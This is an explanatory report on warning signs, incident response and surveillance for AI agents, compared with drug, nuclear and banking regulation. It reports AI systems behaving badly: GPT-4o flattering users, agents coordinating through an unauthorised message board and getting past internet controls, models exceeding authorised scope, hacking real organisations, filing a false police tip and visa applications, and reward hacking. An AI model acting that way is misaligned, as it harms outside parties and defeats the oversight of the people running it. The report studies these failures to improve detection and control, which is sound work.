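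### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had missed a different kind of warning. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had combined several changes in this update, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

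Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' vague complaint and launched the model.

The measurements from the small trial before full release could not have given a warning about GPT-4o's sycophancy, because they tracked users' approval, which the sycophancy increased. Such trials are usually a good way to limit harm, but many people enjoy agreement and praise, at least at first, so they can give a more sycophantic model better ratings. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), acknowledged that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

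The clarity of the testers' warning is debatable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely. It quotes the company's admission that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that no pre-launch evaluation tracked it, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers had noticed a problem but had not identified it. The first signs of emergent behaviour are often this vague, so a company that waits for a precise diagnosis will miss many of them.

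OpenAI rolled the model back quickly. By Sunday 27 April, after watching early use for two days, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because the old version still existed and it controlled every copy of the new one, but the rollback could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already followed.

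OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. The software developer Willison (2025), who had criticised the company's first statement as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

### Warnings that changed a decision

OpenAI also acted on a warning when a limited group of staff using its long-horizon model saw new kinds of failure and the company paused their access. Its existing tests had not captured these failures, which appeared in ordinary use. Few people had the model at that point, so OpenAI could withdraw it from all of them.

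A test led OpenAI to announce on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. At that level, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

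By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Astra result and the Hugging Face incident, so the effect of the test's warning cannot be separated from that of the breach.

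In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This resembles the fault behind the July breach, in which agents also went beyond their assigned task, but this time OpenAI acted before release.

### Who saw the signal, and who could stop

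Some missed warnings were at least as strong as some that changed a decision, and the difference lay largely in what happened to the information. The responders on 27 June had direct evidence of agents communicating in a way nobody had authorised, while on Astra, OpenAI had only an evaluation that left open whether the model had reached a threshold.

In May and June, knowledge of the agents' behaviour stayed with the people who discovered it. They were responsible for particular experiments or security alerts, and the behaviour did not clearly belong to either job. A security responder would naturally ask whether an outsider had broken in or a system needed repair, whereas a specialist in model behaviour would have been more likely to ask why isolated agents were helping one another and what they would do next. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such incidents can require experts from several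 teams, and intends to specify more precisely which teams must take part in the response.

OpenAI already had a process for bringing the Astra result to people who could act on it. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework also requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

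No comparable threshold covered the message board. The framework's levels describe what a model can do, whereas the warnings in May and June concerned what agents were doing. A company can have strict limits on hacking ability and still have no rule for agents that communicate without permission. No threshold applied to the testers' unease about GPT-4o either, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

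A threshold also determines whether doubt leads to caution or to release. OpenAI tightened its controls for Astra because it could not rule out the danger, but it went ahead with the GPT-4o launch because the complaints did not seem strong enough to outweigh the user trial. People who need proof of harm before they stop will usually not act on an early signal, because strong proof tends to appear only when the harm occurs.

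OpenAI paused use of the long-horizon model after failures that the tests had not captured, so a numerical threshold is not always necessary to act on a warning. But this pause was relatively easy because only a limited group had access. The GPT-4o update was ready for release and had good results, and stopping it would have meant overruling those results based on an impression.

Authority to stop work is less useful if someone else can restart it too easily. After the outage in early July, OpenAI resumed its tests within two days, before the responsible leaders understood the agents' behaviour. The company now plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when on-call staff do not respond. Its planned list of triggers includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board.

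Junior staff who are allowed to stop expensive work will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. Researchers may then resent the alerts or press for a higher threshold. Leaving the decision to senior executives reduces needless stops but adds delay, and those executives are also responsible for releasing products on time. A reasonable compromise is to let the staff on duty impose a short pause and to require a more senior group to approve the restart. OpenAI's new plan is a step toward this arrangement, but nobody outside the company can yet tell how well it works.

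### Why a few cases can mislead

Unlike people who read a chronology of a disaster, the on-call staff on 27 June did not know which alert mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but adds that it says this with hindsight. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing what other alerts they received that month and what those turned out to mean.

To measure how good a warning sign is, a company needs four counts: warnings that preceded an incident, warnings that preceded nothing, incidents without a warning, and periods with neither. Incident investigations mostly supply the first. Suppose unauthorised messages between agents appear in 100 tests a year and lead to a serious incident in two of them. Stopping for two days each time would mean losing 200 days of testing to prevent two incidents, which might still be worthwhile if each resembled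 the Hugging Face breach. If the messages appeared in 10,000 tests, the same rule would be unworkable. OpenAI has not published these counts.

Warnings that a company acted on are even harder to evaluate, because acting on them removes the evidence that would show whether they were right. Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done after release, so its case might be a prevented incident or a false alarm. The same is true of the work that OpenAI paused on Astra.

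Companies also choose which cases to publicise. Delaying a model can make a company look careful, and warning that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises its ability. Failures are more likely to become public when people outside the company notice them, as Hugging Face did and as millions of ChatGPT users could. A warning that staff ignored without visible consequences may never appear in a public report.

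All these cases come from one company. Two of the three decisions to stop also followed the Hugging Face breach, so they may reflect that recent scare more than any difference in thresholds or authority. An ambiguous alert in a quiet year would be a better test of OpenAI's new rules, when memories of July 2026 have faded and stopping would delay an important release.

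## Incident response, its speed, and how early detection compares

The rules OpenAI wrote after July apply only to OpenAI. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), all US agencies, published ten voluntary practices for any organisation that trains or tests advanced AI agents. The title uses the term "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The term does not mean that the systems are cleverer than people.

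### The ten practices

In ordinary computer security, a system or its data is the target of an incident, so the agencies needed a term for cases in which the AI system is the source. According to the National Law Review, they define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromise the rules or security measures that limit the task or keep people in charge. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Neither has to involve hacking. An agent can cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission.

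The practices follow five stages.

**To prepare (practices 1 and 2)**, operators give each agent only the access its task requires, run it on single-use infrastructure where possible, and let it reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also hold drills, agree on a way to score severity and bring in outside auditors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a run should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

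Practices 3 and 4 cover detection. Operators define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also place canaries, which are decoys in places no agent should be able to reach. Canaries are useful against unknown hazards because they reveal an escape even if nobody predicted the route. The agencies also want operators to red-team their monitors and prevent agents from accessing the logs.

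In the response stage (practices 5 and 6), staff preserve the model, its environment and its logs, including those of blocked actions. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them. Operators automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, cancel any credentials the agents obtained and remove hidden channels. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that agents can keep acting through other connected services, so isolating one computer may not be enough.

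**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, operators rebuild from versions they have verified and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They record the remaining risk and who accepted it. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would not have met this practice, because nobody had dealt with the agents' message board.

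**Report (practices 8, 9 and 10).** Operators notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, meet their legal reporting duties and, where appropriate, share details with the public as early as feasible. The agencies also invite voluntary reports of near misses.

Most of this is established security practice adapted to agents, and it is too new for anyone to have measured whether it shortens incidents.

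### What the practices leave out

The strongest complaint so far is that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, rather than for the victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. Under the practices, for example, a laboratory should cancel the credentials it controls, which leaves a victim to find and cancel the rest.

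The complaint about the audience is fair, although under practice 8 laboratories should notify third parties, even those that were not the final target. The agencies' choice to address laboratories is also defensible, because only the laboratory can stop the agent at its source. Mitiga's executive has a commercial reason to want more guidance for ordinary companies. Still, a police department whose website receives a false report from an agent needs guidance on how to respond, which the ten practices for laboratories don't provide.

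He also objects to the definition. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and therefore not primarily a control incident. That distinction helps investigators find the cause, but the damage to the victim is the same.

The definition also excludes much emergent behaviour. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, would not count because it broke no rule that its operator had set. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, proposed a broader category for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. Its examples include sycophancy and reward hacking. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering guidance on such cases but has set no deadline.

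### How long incidents stay hidden

Manifold Security, an AI-security company, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October the ledger listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

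That figure combines three delays: the time until the company detects the incident, the time until it notifies the people affected, and the time until it tells the public. Better monitoring shortens the time to detection, while the other two depend mostly on lawyers, investigators and managers. The dates of some recent incidents allow a partial separation, with every figure counted from the first action:

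| Incident | Detected | Affected party notified | Disclosed to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, July | 3 days | – | 10 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | 72 days | 81 days | 83 days |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, earliest case in April | 84 to 113 days | – | 91 to 120 days |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | – | 84 days | – |
| Google's Gemini, May | About 4 months, to confirmation | – | – |

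The false tip is the best-documented incident. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The site's spam filter stopped the tip before it reached an investigator.

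Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Of the 81 days before Anthropic told the police, 72 passed before it discovered the tip. Even if it had told them within an hour of discovery, they would have waited more than ten weeks.

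Anthropic's hacking tests show the same pattern. Three models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, with the first incident in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments connected. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and disclosed the incidents a week later. Anthropic responded quickly once the review began, but by then the first incident was about three months old.

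The other two cases are harder to interpret. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, including non-public files. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that the agent is not believed to have reached personal medical information. The 84 days reported by TechRadar cover the time from the breach to OpenAI's notice to Australia, and may include a long investigation, a late discovery or both. The four months in Google's case end when the company confirmed that Gemini had breached three companies, and someone may have suspected this well before then.

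An organisation that learns of a breach late can also lose evidence. TechRadar points out that many companies keep their logs for 90 days. With that limit, an organisation that learned of a breach on day 84 would have six days to save the logs from the breach's first day, and one that learned after four months would already have lost them.

Slow detection also allows faults to recur. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* describes an Anthropic test model that submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Officials processed none of them. If anyone had noticed the application in May, it would have served as an early warning and given Anthropic at least two months to prevent the other 19.

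Surveys of ordinary companies give far shorter times. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, respondents estimated that detecting an insider incident took about seven hours and responding took another eight, Help Net Security reports. However, they attributed an average of only 28% of such incidents to AI or autonomous systems, and their estimates leave out incidents that nobody has noticed yet. In a poll by another vendor, ServiceNow, only 36% of security leaders said they could contain an agent incident within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*.

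The ledger similarly contains only incidents that somebody disclosed, and an incident from September could appear on 30 October only if disclosure took less than two months. The 70-day median is therefore probably lower than the median for all incidents, including those still hidden. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Only 24% of the incidents in the ledger were disclosed with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

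### What the law requires

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published the false tip, the Trump administration said that AI companies must notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the statement came from officials of the new Super Intelligence Force. UA.News notes that the report of this demand did not specify how the government would check compliance or what penalties it might impose.

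Firm deadlines exist elsewhere, mostly for severe harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but takes effect only in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the accompanying voluntary code suggests two to 15 days, depending on the harm. CISA has proposed a 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents at US critical infrastructure, and Tech Jacks Solutions advises companies to check their plans against it.

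These periods generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't cover the 72 days in which Anthropic did not know about the false tip. A strict deadline could even make a company less eager to look for incidents, because the duty to report begins only when it finds one. Regulators could reduce that incentive by also requiring companies to monitor for incidents.

Short deadlines can also make reports less accurate. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The forum is an industry body whose members benefit from longer deadlines, but a report written after a day may well name the wrong cause. A brief first notice followed by a full report would solve most of this problem. The forum also warns that a duty to report is no substitute for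 the ability to respond, which the October practices are meant to build.

### What a staged release saves

If detection is slow, a company can still limit how much damage occurs in the meantime by releasing the model in stages.

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million turns a day and fails in 35 of every 100,000, about the rate OpenAI measured for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. These invented traffic figures give 3,500 failures a day. If it takes seven days to notice the fault and withdraw the model, a full release produces about 24,500 failures:

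10,000,000 × 35/100,000 × 7 = 24,500

A release to 1% of users produces about 245 in the same week.

This hundredfold reduction assumes that the fault takes seven days to find at either scale, which depends on how the company looks for it. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random turns a day and recognise the fault whenever they see it. They see an average of 0.35 cases a day at either scale, so they need about eight and a half days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By then the fault has occurred about 300 times in the small release and 30,000 times in the full one.

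If the company instead waits for a certain number of complaints, much of the benefit of a small first stage disappears. One percent of users send about 1% of the complaints, so the company may take a hundred times as long to reach that number. By then there have been as many failures as in a full release, though over a much longer period. A small first stage therefore helps most when the company monitors it much more closely than it could monitor all users.

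The first users in a staged release also have to resemble later ones. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies, then to 150 more organisations. This was a sensible way to limit misuse of a model skilled at finding security flaws, but those companies' use would reveal little about how the general public would use it. A small release also tests interactions between agents poorly, because 1% as many agents form only about 0.01% as many pairs. And a trial that measures the wrong thing can make a fault look like an improvement, as user approval did with GPT-4o.

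### When the first failure is irreversible

The calculation assumes that 245 failures are a hundredth as bad as 24,500. This is reasonable for fabricated facts or rude replies, where the harms add up and most can be corrected, but it is wrong when a single failure causes irreversible harm, such as a death or the release of a dangerous pathogen.

Suppose such a failure occurs once in 10 million turns. At 1% of traffic, it would happen once in 100 days on average, so a seven-day trial has a 93% chance of ending without one. When the company then widens the release, the chance of a failure on the first full day is 63%, and the trial has only postponed it. In the other 7% of cases, the trial reveals the fault only because the harm has already happened, so the lead time is zero.

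Incident response can still limit further harm after the first. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend emergency protocols for failures of human oversight that could spread through essential services. But preventing the first harm requires a test that brings out the behaviour beforehand, a check that blocks the action, or a setting in which the action can do no damage.

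Near misses give a company another chance to act before any irreversible harm, if it records and correctly interprets them. If nine attempts fail harmlessly for every one that succeeds, and each attempt is independent, there is a 90% chance that the first attempt is a near miss. If staff dismiss near misses until they have seen ten, the chance of acting before harm falls to about 35%, because the first ten attempts all have to fail. This is a good reason for the agencies to ask for reports of near misses as well as incidents, though such reports do not help if the behaviour always succeeds on the first attempt.

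### Turning incidents into tests

An incident shows testers a failure they might never have imagined. They can preserve the sequence of events, rebuild it with simulated systems in place of real ones, and run it on other models. If they vary the details and count the failures, they also get a failure rate, which a single incident cannot provide. AISI did something like this in the September simulation that followed its July test.

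Old records are useful too. Anthropic's review began with hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases the company found came from tests built by the same partner. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic then extended the review to tests that used real websites, to its own staff's use of Claude and to training. The wider review found faults that no hacking test would have measured: form submissions, including the false tip, and models that bypassed restrictions on data.

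Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live classifier and new transcript monitors that were added after the incidents. These checks should catch repeats, but Yang and colleagues found that training a monitor on known faults can make it worse at detecting others. Replaying an incident has a similar limit, because it shows that the new controls stop that sequence but gives little evidence that they would stop a different route to the same result. Testers therefore need variations that the people who fixed the fault have not seen.

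The incident can also be hard to reproduce. Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that a model may act differently when it meets the same situation again. A single clean replay therefore proves little. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 10% would take about 30 clean replays.

### Comparing early detection with response

Early detection can prevent the first harm, while response can only limit it and prevent repeats. The two overlap because detection is the second stage of the agencies' response process, and the same monitor can give early warning of a recurring fault and detect one that has already done damage. The useful question is how much to spend on finding harmful behaviour before it affects anyone.

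Early detection costs money even when there is nothing to find. Response costs less in quiet periods but a great deal during an incident, and outsiders bear part of that cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects two serious incidents a year at $15 million each. Early detection costs $10 million a year, and false alarms cost another $4 million. If the monitor catches half of the incidents in time and staff act on 80% of those warnings, early detection prevents 0.8 incidents a year and saves $12 million, which is $2 million less than it costs. If staff act on every warning from the same monitor, it prevents one incident a year and saves $15 million, which is $1 million more than it costs. The calculation leaves out irreversible harm, which can justify a much larger budget.

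Early testing also carries a risk that budgets rarely account for. The Hugging Face breach, AISI's July incident and Anthropic's hacking cases all arose in tests meant to reveal what models could do, often with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its cases. Tests for dangerous behaviour can therefore cause the first harm from it unless they are properly contained. This is a reason to contain tests better, since a company that stopped testing would encounter the same behaviour later, when its models had more users.

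False alarms are mainly a drawback of early detection. A company that waits for confirmed harm will rarely stop a harmless model, but confirmation takes time. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation responding to an incident may also shut down far more than necessary if it cannot tell how far the incident extends. Good monitoring records also reduce that risk.

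Incident response can reveal hazards that no tester imagined if a victim notices the damage and reports it, as Hugging Face did. But the police in Philadelphia did not know that an AI model had written to them, and Anthropic found the tip by searching its own records. Many of the behaviours in this autumn's disclosures left little for a victim to notice, so waiting for complaints is a much weaker way to find such faults than actively looking for them.

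Incidents are the most convincing evidence that a behaviour can cause real-world harm, but tests and simulations are better for measuring how often the behaviour occurs.

No controlled comparison of early detection with incident response has yet been found, so the case for either rests on calculations like these and on individual incidents. A direct trial would be hard to run. If 2% of AI projects had a serious incident and early detection halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to leave half the projects without early detection, which few companies would accept for their most capable models.

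Researchers could run a smaller experiment by planting harmless faults in models, as in the blind auditing games, and releasing those models in a simulated company alongside fault-free ones. Some teams would receive early warnings and others only reports of damage. The researchers would then count how many simulated users each fault reached before a team stopped it, and how many fault-free models each team stopped by mistake.

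## Testing before use and surveillance after it in medicine, nuclear power and banking

No one has yet run such an experiment, so the longest records come from other fields. Regulators of drugs, nuclear plants and banks have spent decades dealing with harms that their tests missed, and they have kept count of those harms.

### What drug trials miss

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, the FDA had acted on new safety risks in 71 of them (32%). It had added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and issued 59 safety communications, and three drugs had been withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

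One reason is that the trials are small. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients experiences a particular harm, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases if a million people take the drug.

Even that assumes doctors can tell that the drug caused the harm, which is difficult when the harm is also a common illness. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. That increase would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks for every million people who took the drug. But with 500 patients on the drug and 500 on a placebo, there would be about seven or eight heart attacks in the drug group and five in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial would need about 7,700 patients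 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

AI developers have the same problem detecting an increase in faults that every model already has. OpenAI's graders found fabricated facts in 268 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 322 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Looking for a first case would not reveal that increase, because both models already have the fault. A developer would need about 155,000 graded replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting it. Producing and grading that many replies takes a routine amount of computing, whereas a drug company would struggle to recruit 155,000 patients. Sample size is therefore a much smaller obstacle for AI than for medicine, at least for faults that a grader recognises.

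Longer tests are harder to arrange. A six-month trial can't detect a side effect that takes two years to develop, however many patients enrol. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Some harms from chatbots, such as emotional dependence, may also build up over months in the same person, and a million short simulated conversations would not reveal them.

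The 32% reflects safety problems that trials missed. It leaves out every drug that failed its trials, so it doesn't measure how much harm testing prevented or how well trials work overall. Most of the discoveries changed how doctors used a drug, and only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn.

The count also depends on the regulator. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* identified 53 new medicines that at least one of four national regulators had warned about or withdrawn. All four had acted on only 17. The French regulator had issued warnings for 50 of the 53, and the Spanish regulator for 21.

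The definition of a safety action matters as much. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 fast-tracked cancer drugs (69%), far above the 32% figure, but it counted routine additions to the warnings on the label. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. Comparisons of AI companies by their number of reported incidents are likely to have the same problem.

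### What surveillance of drugs adds, and how slowly

After approval, many more people take a drug, including kinds of patient the trials left out, and they take it for longer. Surveillance can then find harms that the trials could not, but regulators may still take years to act. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports that for drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first reported adverse reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. The sample contains only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how often an early report was a false alarm. Some of the delay was probably reasonable caution about weak evidence.

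Downing and colleagues also looked for features known at approval that were associated with later safety problems. Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which can rest on less complete evidence, and among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Time pressure could explain the second result, but reviewers may also take longest over doubtful drugs. Either way, a regulator could use such features to decide which products to watch most closely. AI companies could check whether models they tested for less time had more faults after release.

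A four-year delay would be too long for AI. A chatbot that handles ten million turns of conversation a day would handle about 15 billion in that time. Doctors usually adopt a new drug gradually, whereas a company can release a new model to every user in a day.

The same speed can make surveillance faster. A rare fault could appear many times on the first day, and the company could have a record of every case. Drug regulators, by contrast, rely heavily on doctors and patients to report what they notice. A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw it much faster than a regulator can withdraw a drug. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours.

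Drug regulators have a large advantage because the product they monitor stays the same. Evidence from a drug's first year of sale still applies in its tenth. OpenAI's deployment study alone covered four model releases in about seven months, so a slow investigation may end with a finding about a model that few people still use. The finding can still be useful, because faults can carry over, as calculator hacking did from GPT-5.1 to later models. But the rate of calculator hacking changed so much between versions that the old measurement was a poor predictor of the new rate.

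### How the US nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to learn mainly by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead studies precursors, events that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

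The programme estimates how close each event came to an accident. Analysts use an event tree, a branching diagram of the safety systems that have to work after something goes wrong. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure probability, and calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the method. A plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage then requires both emergency diesel generators to fail (1 in 30 for each), a backup pump to fail (1 in 50), and the operators to fail to restore power in time (1 in 10):

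1/30 × 1/30 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 450,000

If one generator was already broken when the power failed, the first factor becomes 1 and the risk rises to 1 in 15,000. The two events might look almost the same to someone watching the plant, since in both the power went out and the reactor shut down safely.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the basic threshold for a precursor at a probability of 1 in 1 million. It calls an event "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000. For events that disturb a running plant, such as a loss of power, the threshold can be higher, depending on the plant.

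At the Waterford nuclear plant, for example, a main transformer failed and caught fire on 21 March 2024, and the reactor shut down automatically (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The fire also damaged a second transformer, which cut outside power to one of the plant's safety-related electrical supplies, and a diesel generator took over. The valves that control the flow of water to the steam generators switched to manual, so operators had to close them partway by hand. The fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

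Analysts modelled a reactor shutdown with the second transformer out of action and calculated a 6 in a million chance of core damage. Waterford's own threshold for this kind of event was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July did count, although its chance of core damage was only 4 in a million. A count of precursors would therefore include the less risky event and leave out the fire.

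The scores also matter more than the count because a few precursors can carry most of the risk. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total. An AI company that tracks only the number of alarms it gets each month could miss the one that matters, as OpenAI did when its staff found isolated agents using a message board.

### Whether precursors predicted accidents

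No direct test of this has yet been found, and one would be hard to carry out. Analysts can add up the scores to estimate how often to expect accidents. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The events of 1980 and 1981 implied 0.16, about a fourteenth of the earlier rate.

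No US commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island. Over 45 years with roughly 100 reactors, the estimated rate from the 1970s would have produced about ten accidents, so the risk must have fallen or the estimate was too high. The estimated rate from 1980 and 1981 would have produced about 0.7 accidents on average, with a 49% chance of none. At a rate ten times lower, the chance of none would be 93%. The accident record is consistent with both of these last two rates, so it can't show whether the later scores were accurate.

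Trends in the scores are hard to interpret too. Sattison warns against drawing overall risk trends from the programme's reports up to 1997, because the NRC kept changing how it selected and modelled events. AI companies will have the same difficulty whenever they replace the model that grades their records. Analysis can also come too late to serve as a warning. The programme skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with current ones, and did not finish analysing the skipped events until 1997.

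The programme is more clearly useful for finding patterns that would not show up at any single plant. Hunter reports 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the three years to 2024, which ties the record for any three-year period, although the ten-year trend is not statistically significant. The NRC can investigate the generators without waiting for an accident.

### What AI companies could borrow from the nuclear programme

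The reporting system would transfer most easily to AI. US nuclear plants must by law report failures of safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". In 2024 the plants sent in 165 reports, and a first screening removed 141, leaving a manageable 24 to analyse. However, the American agencies ask for reports of AI near misses only on a voluntary basis, and an AI company's inspectors would have far more than 165 records to read.

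The probabilities are much harder to transfer. Engineers know which systems must fail before a power cut damages a reactor core, and decades of tests show how often each one fails. Nobody has similarly mapped the steps by which a message between two isolated agents could lead to an attack on an outside company. Even in the nuclear industry, the 1990 report listed 28 precursors alongside 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to analyse or had too little information about. For AI, most events would currently belong in the second group. Sattison treats events that don't fit the model as possible evidence that the model is inadequate, and the same rule is sensible for emergent AI behaviour.

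Multiplying probabilities also requires the safeguards to fail independently. If the two generators in the example shared a faulty part and always failed together, the risk would be 1 in 15,000 even when both appeared to be in working order. Copies of an AI model share almost everything, so a fault in one is present in all of them, and a monitor built on the same model may fail on the same cases. An AI agent may also look for a way around a safeguard that blocks it, a problem nuclear engineers rarely face with equipment such as pumps.

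Even without the arithmetic, a company's staff can ask after each near miss which safeguards failed, which were left, and whether one cause could defeat all the remaining ones. When OpenAI's responders found the message board on 27 June, the isolation between agents had already failed. The remaining safeguards would have been the controls over internet access, which agents had got past in May, and the responders themselves.

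### How bank stress tests work

Unlike a nuclear precursor, which is a real event, the event in a bank stress test is invented by the regulator. The test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital after a severe recession. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else bears them.

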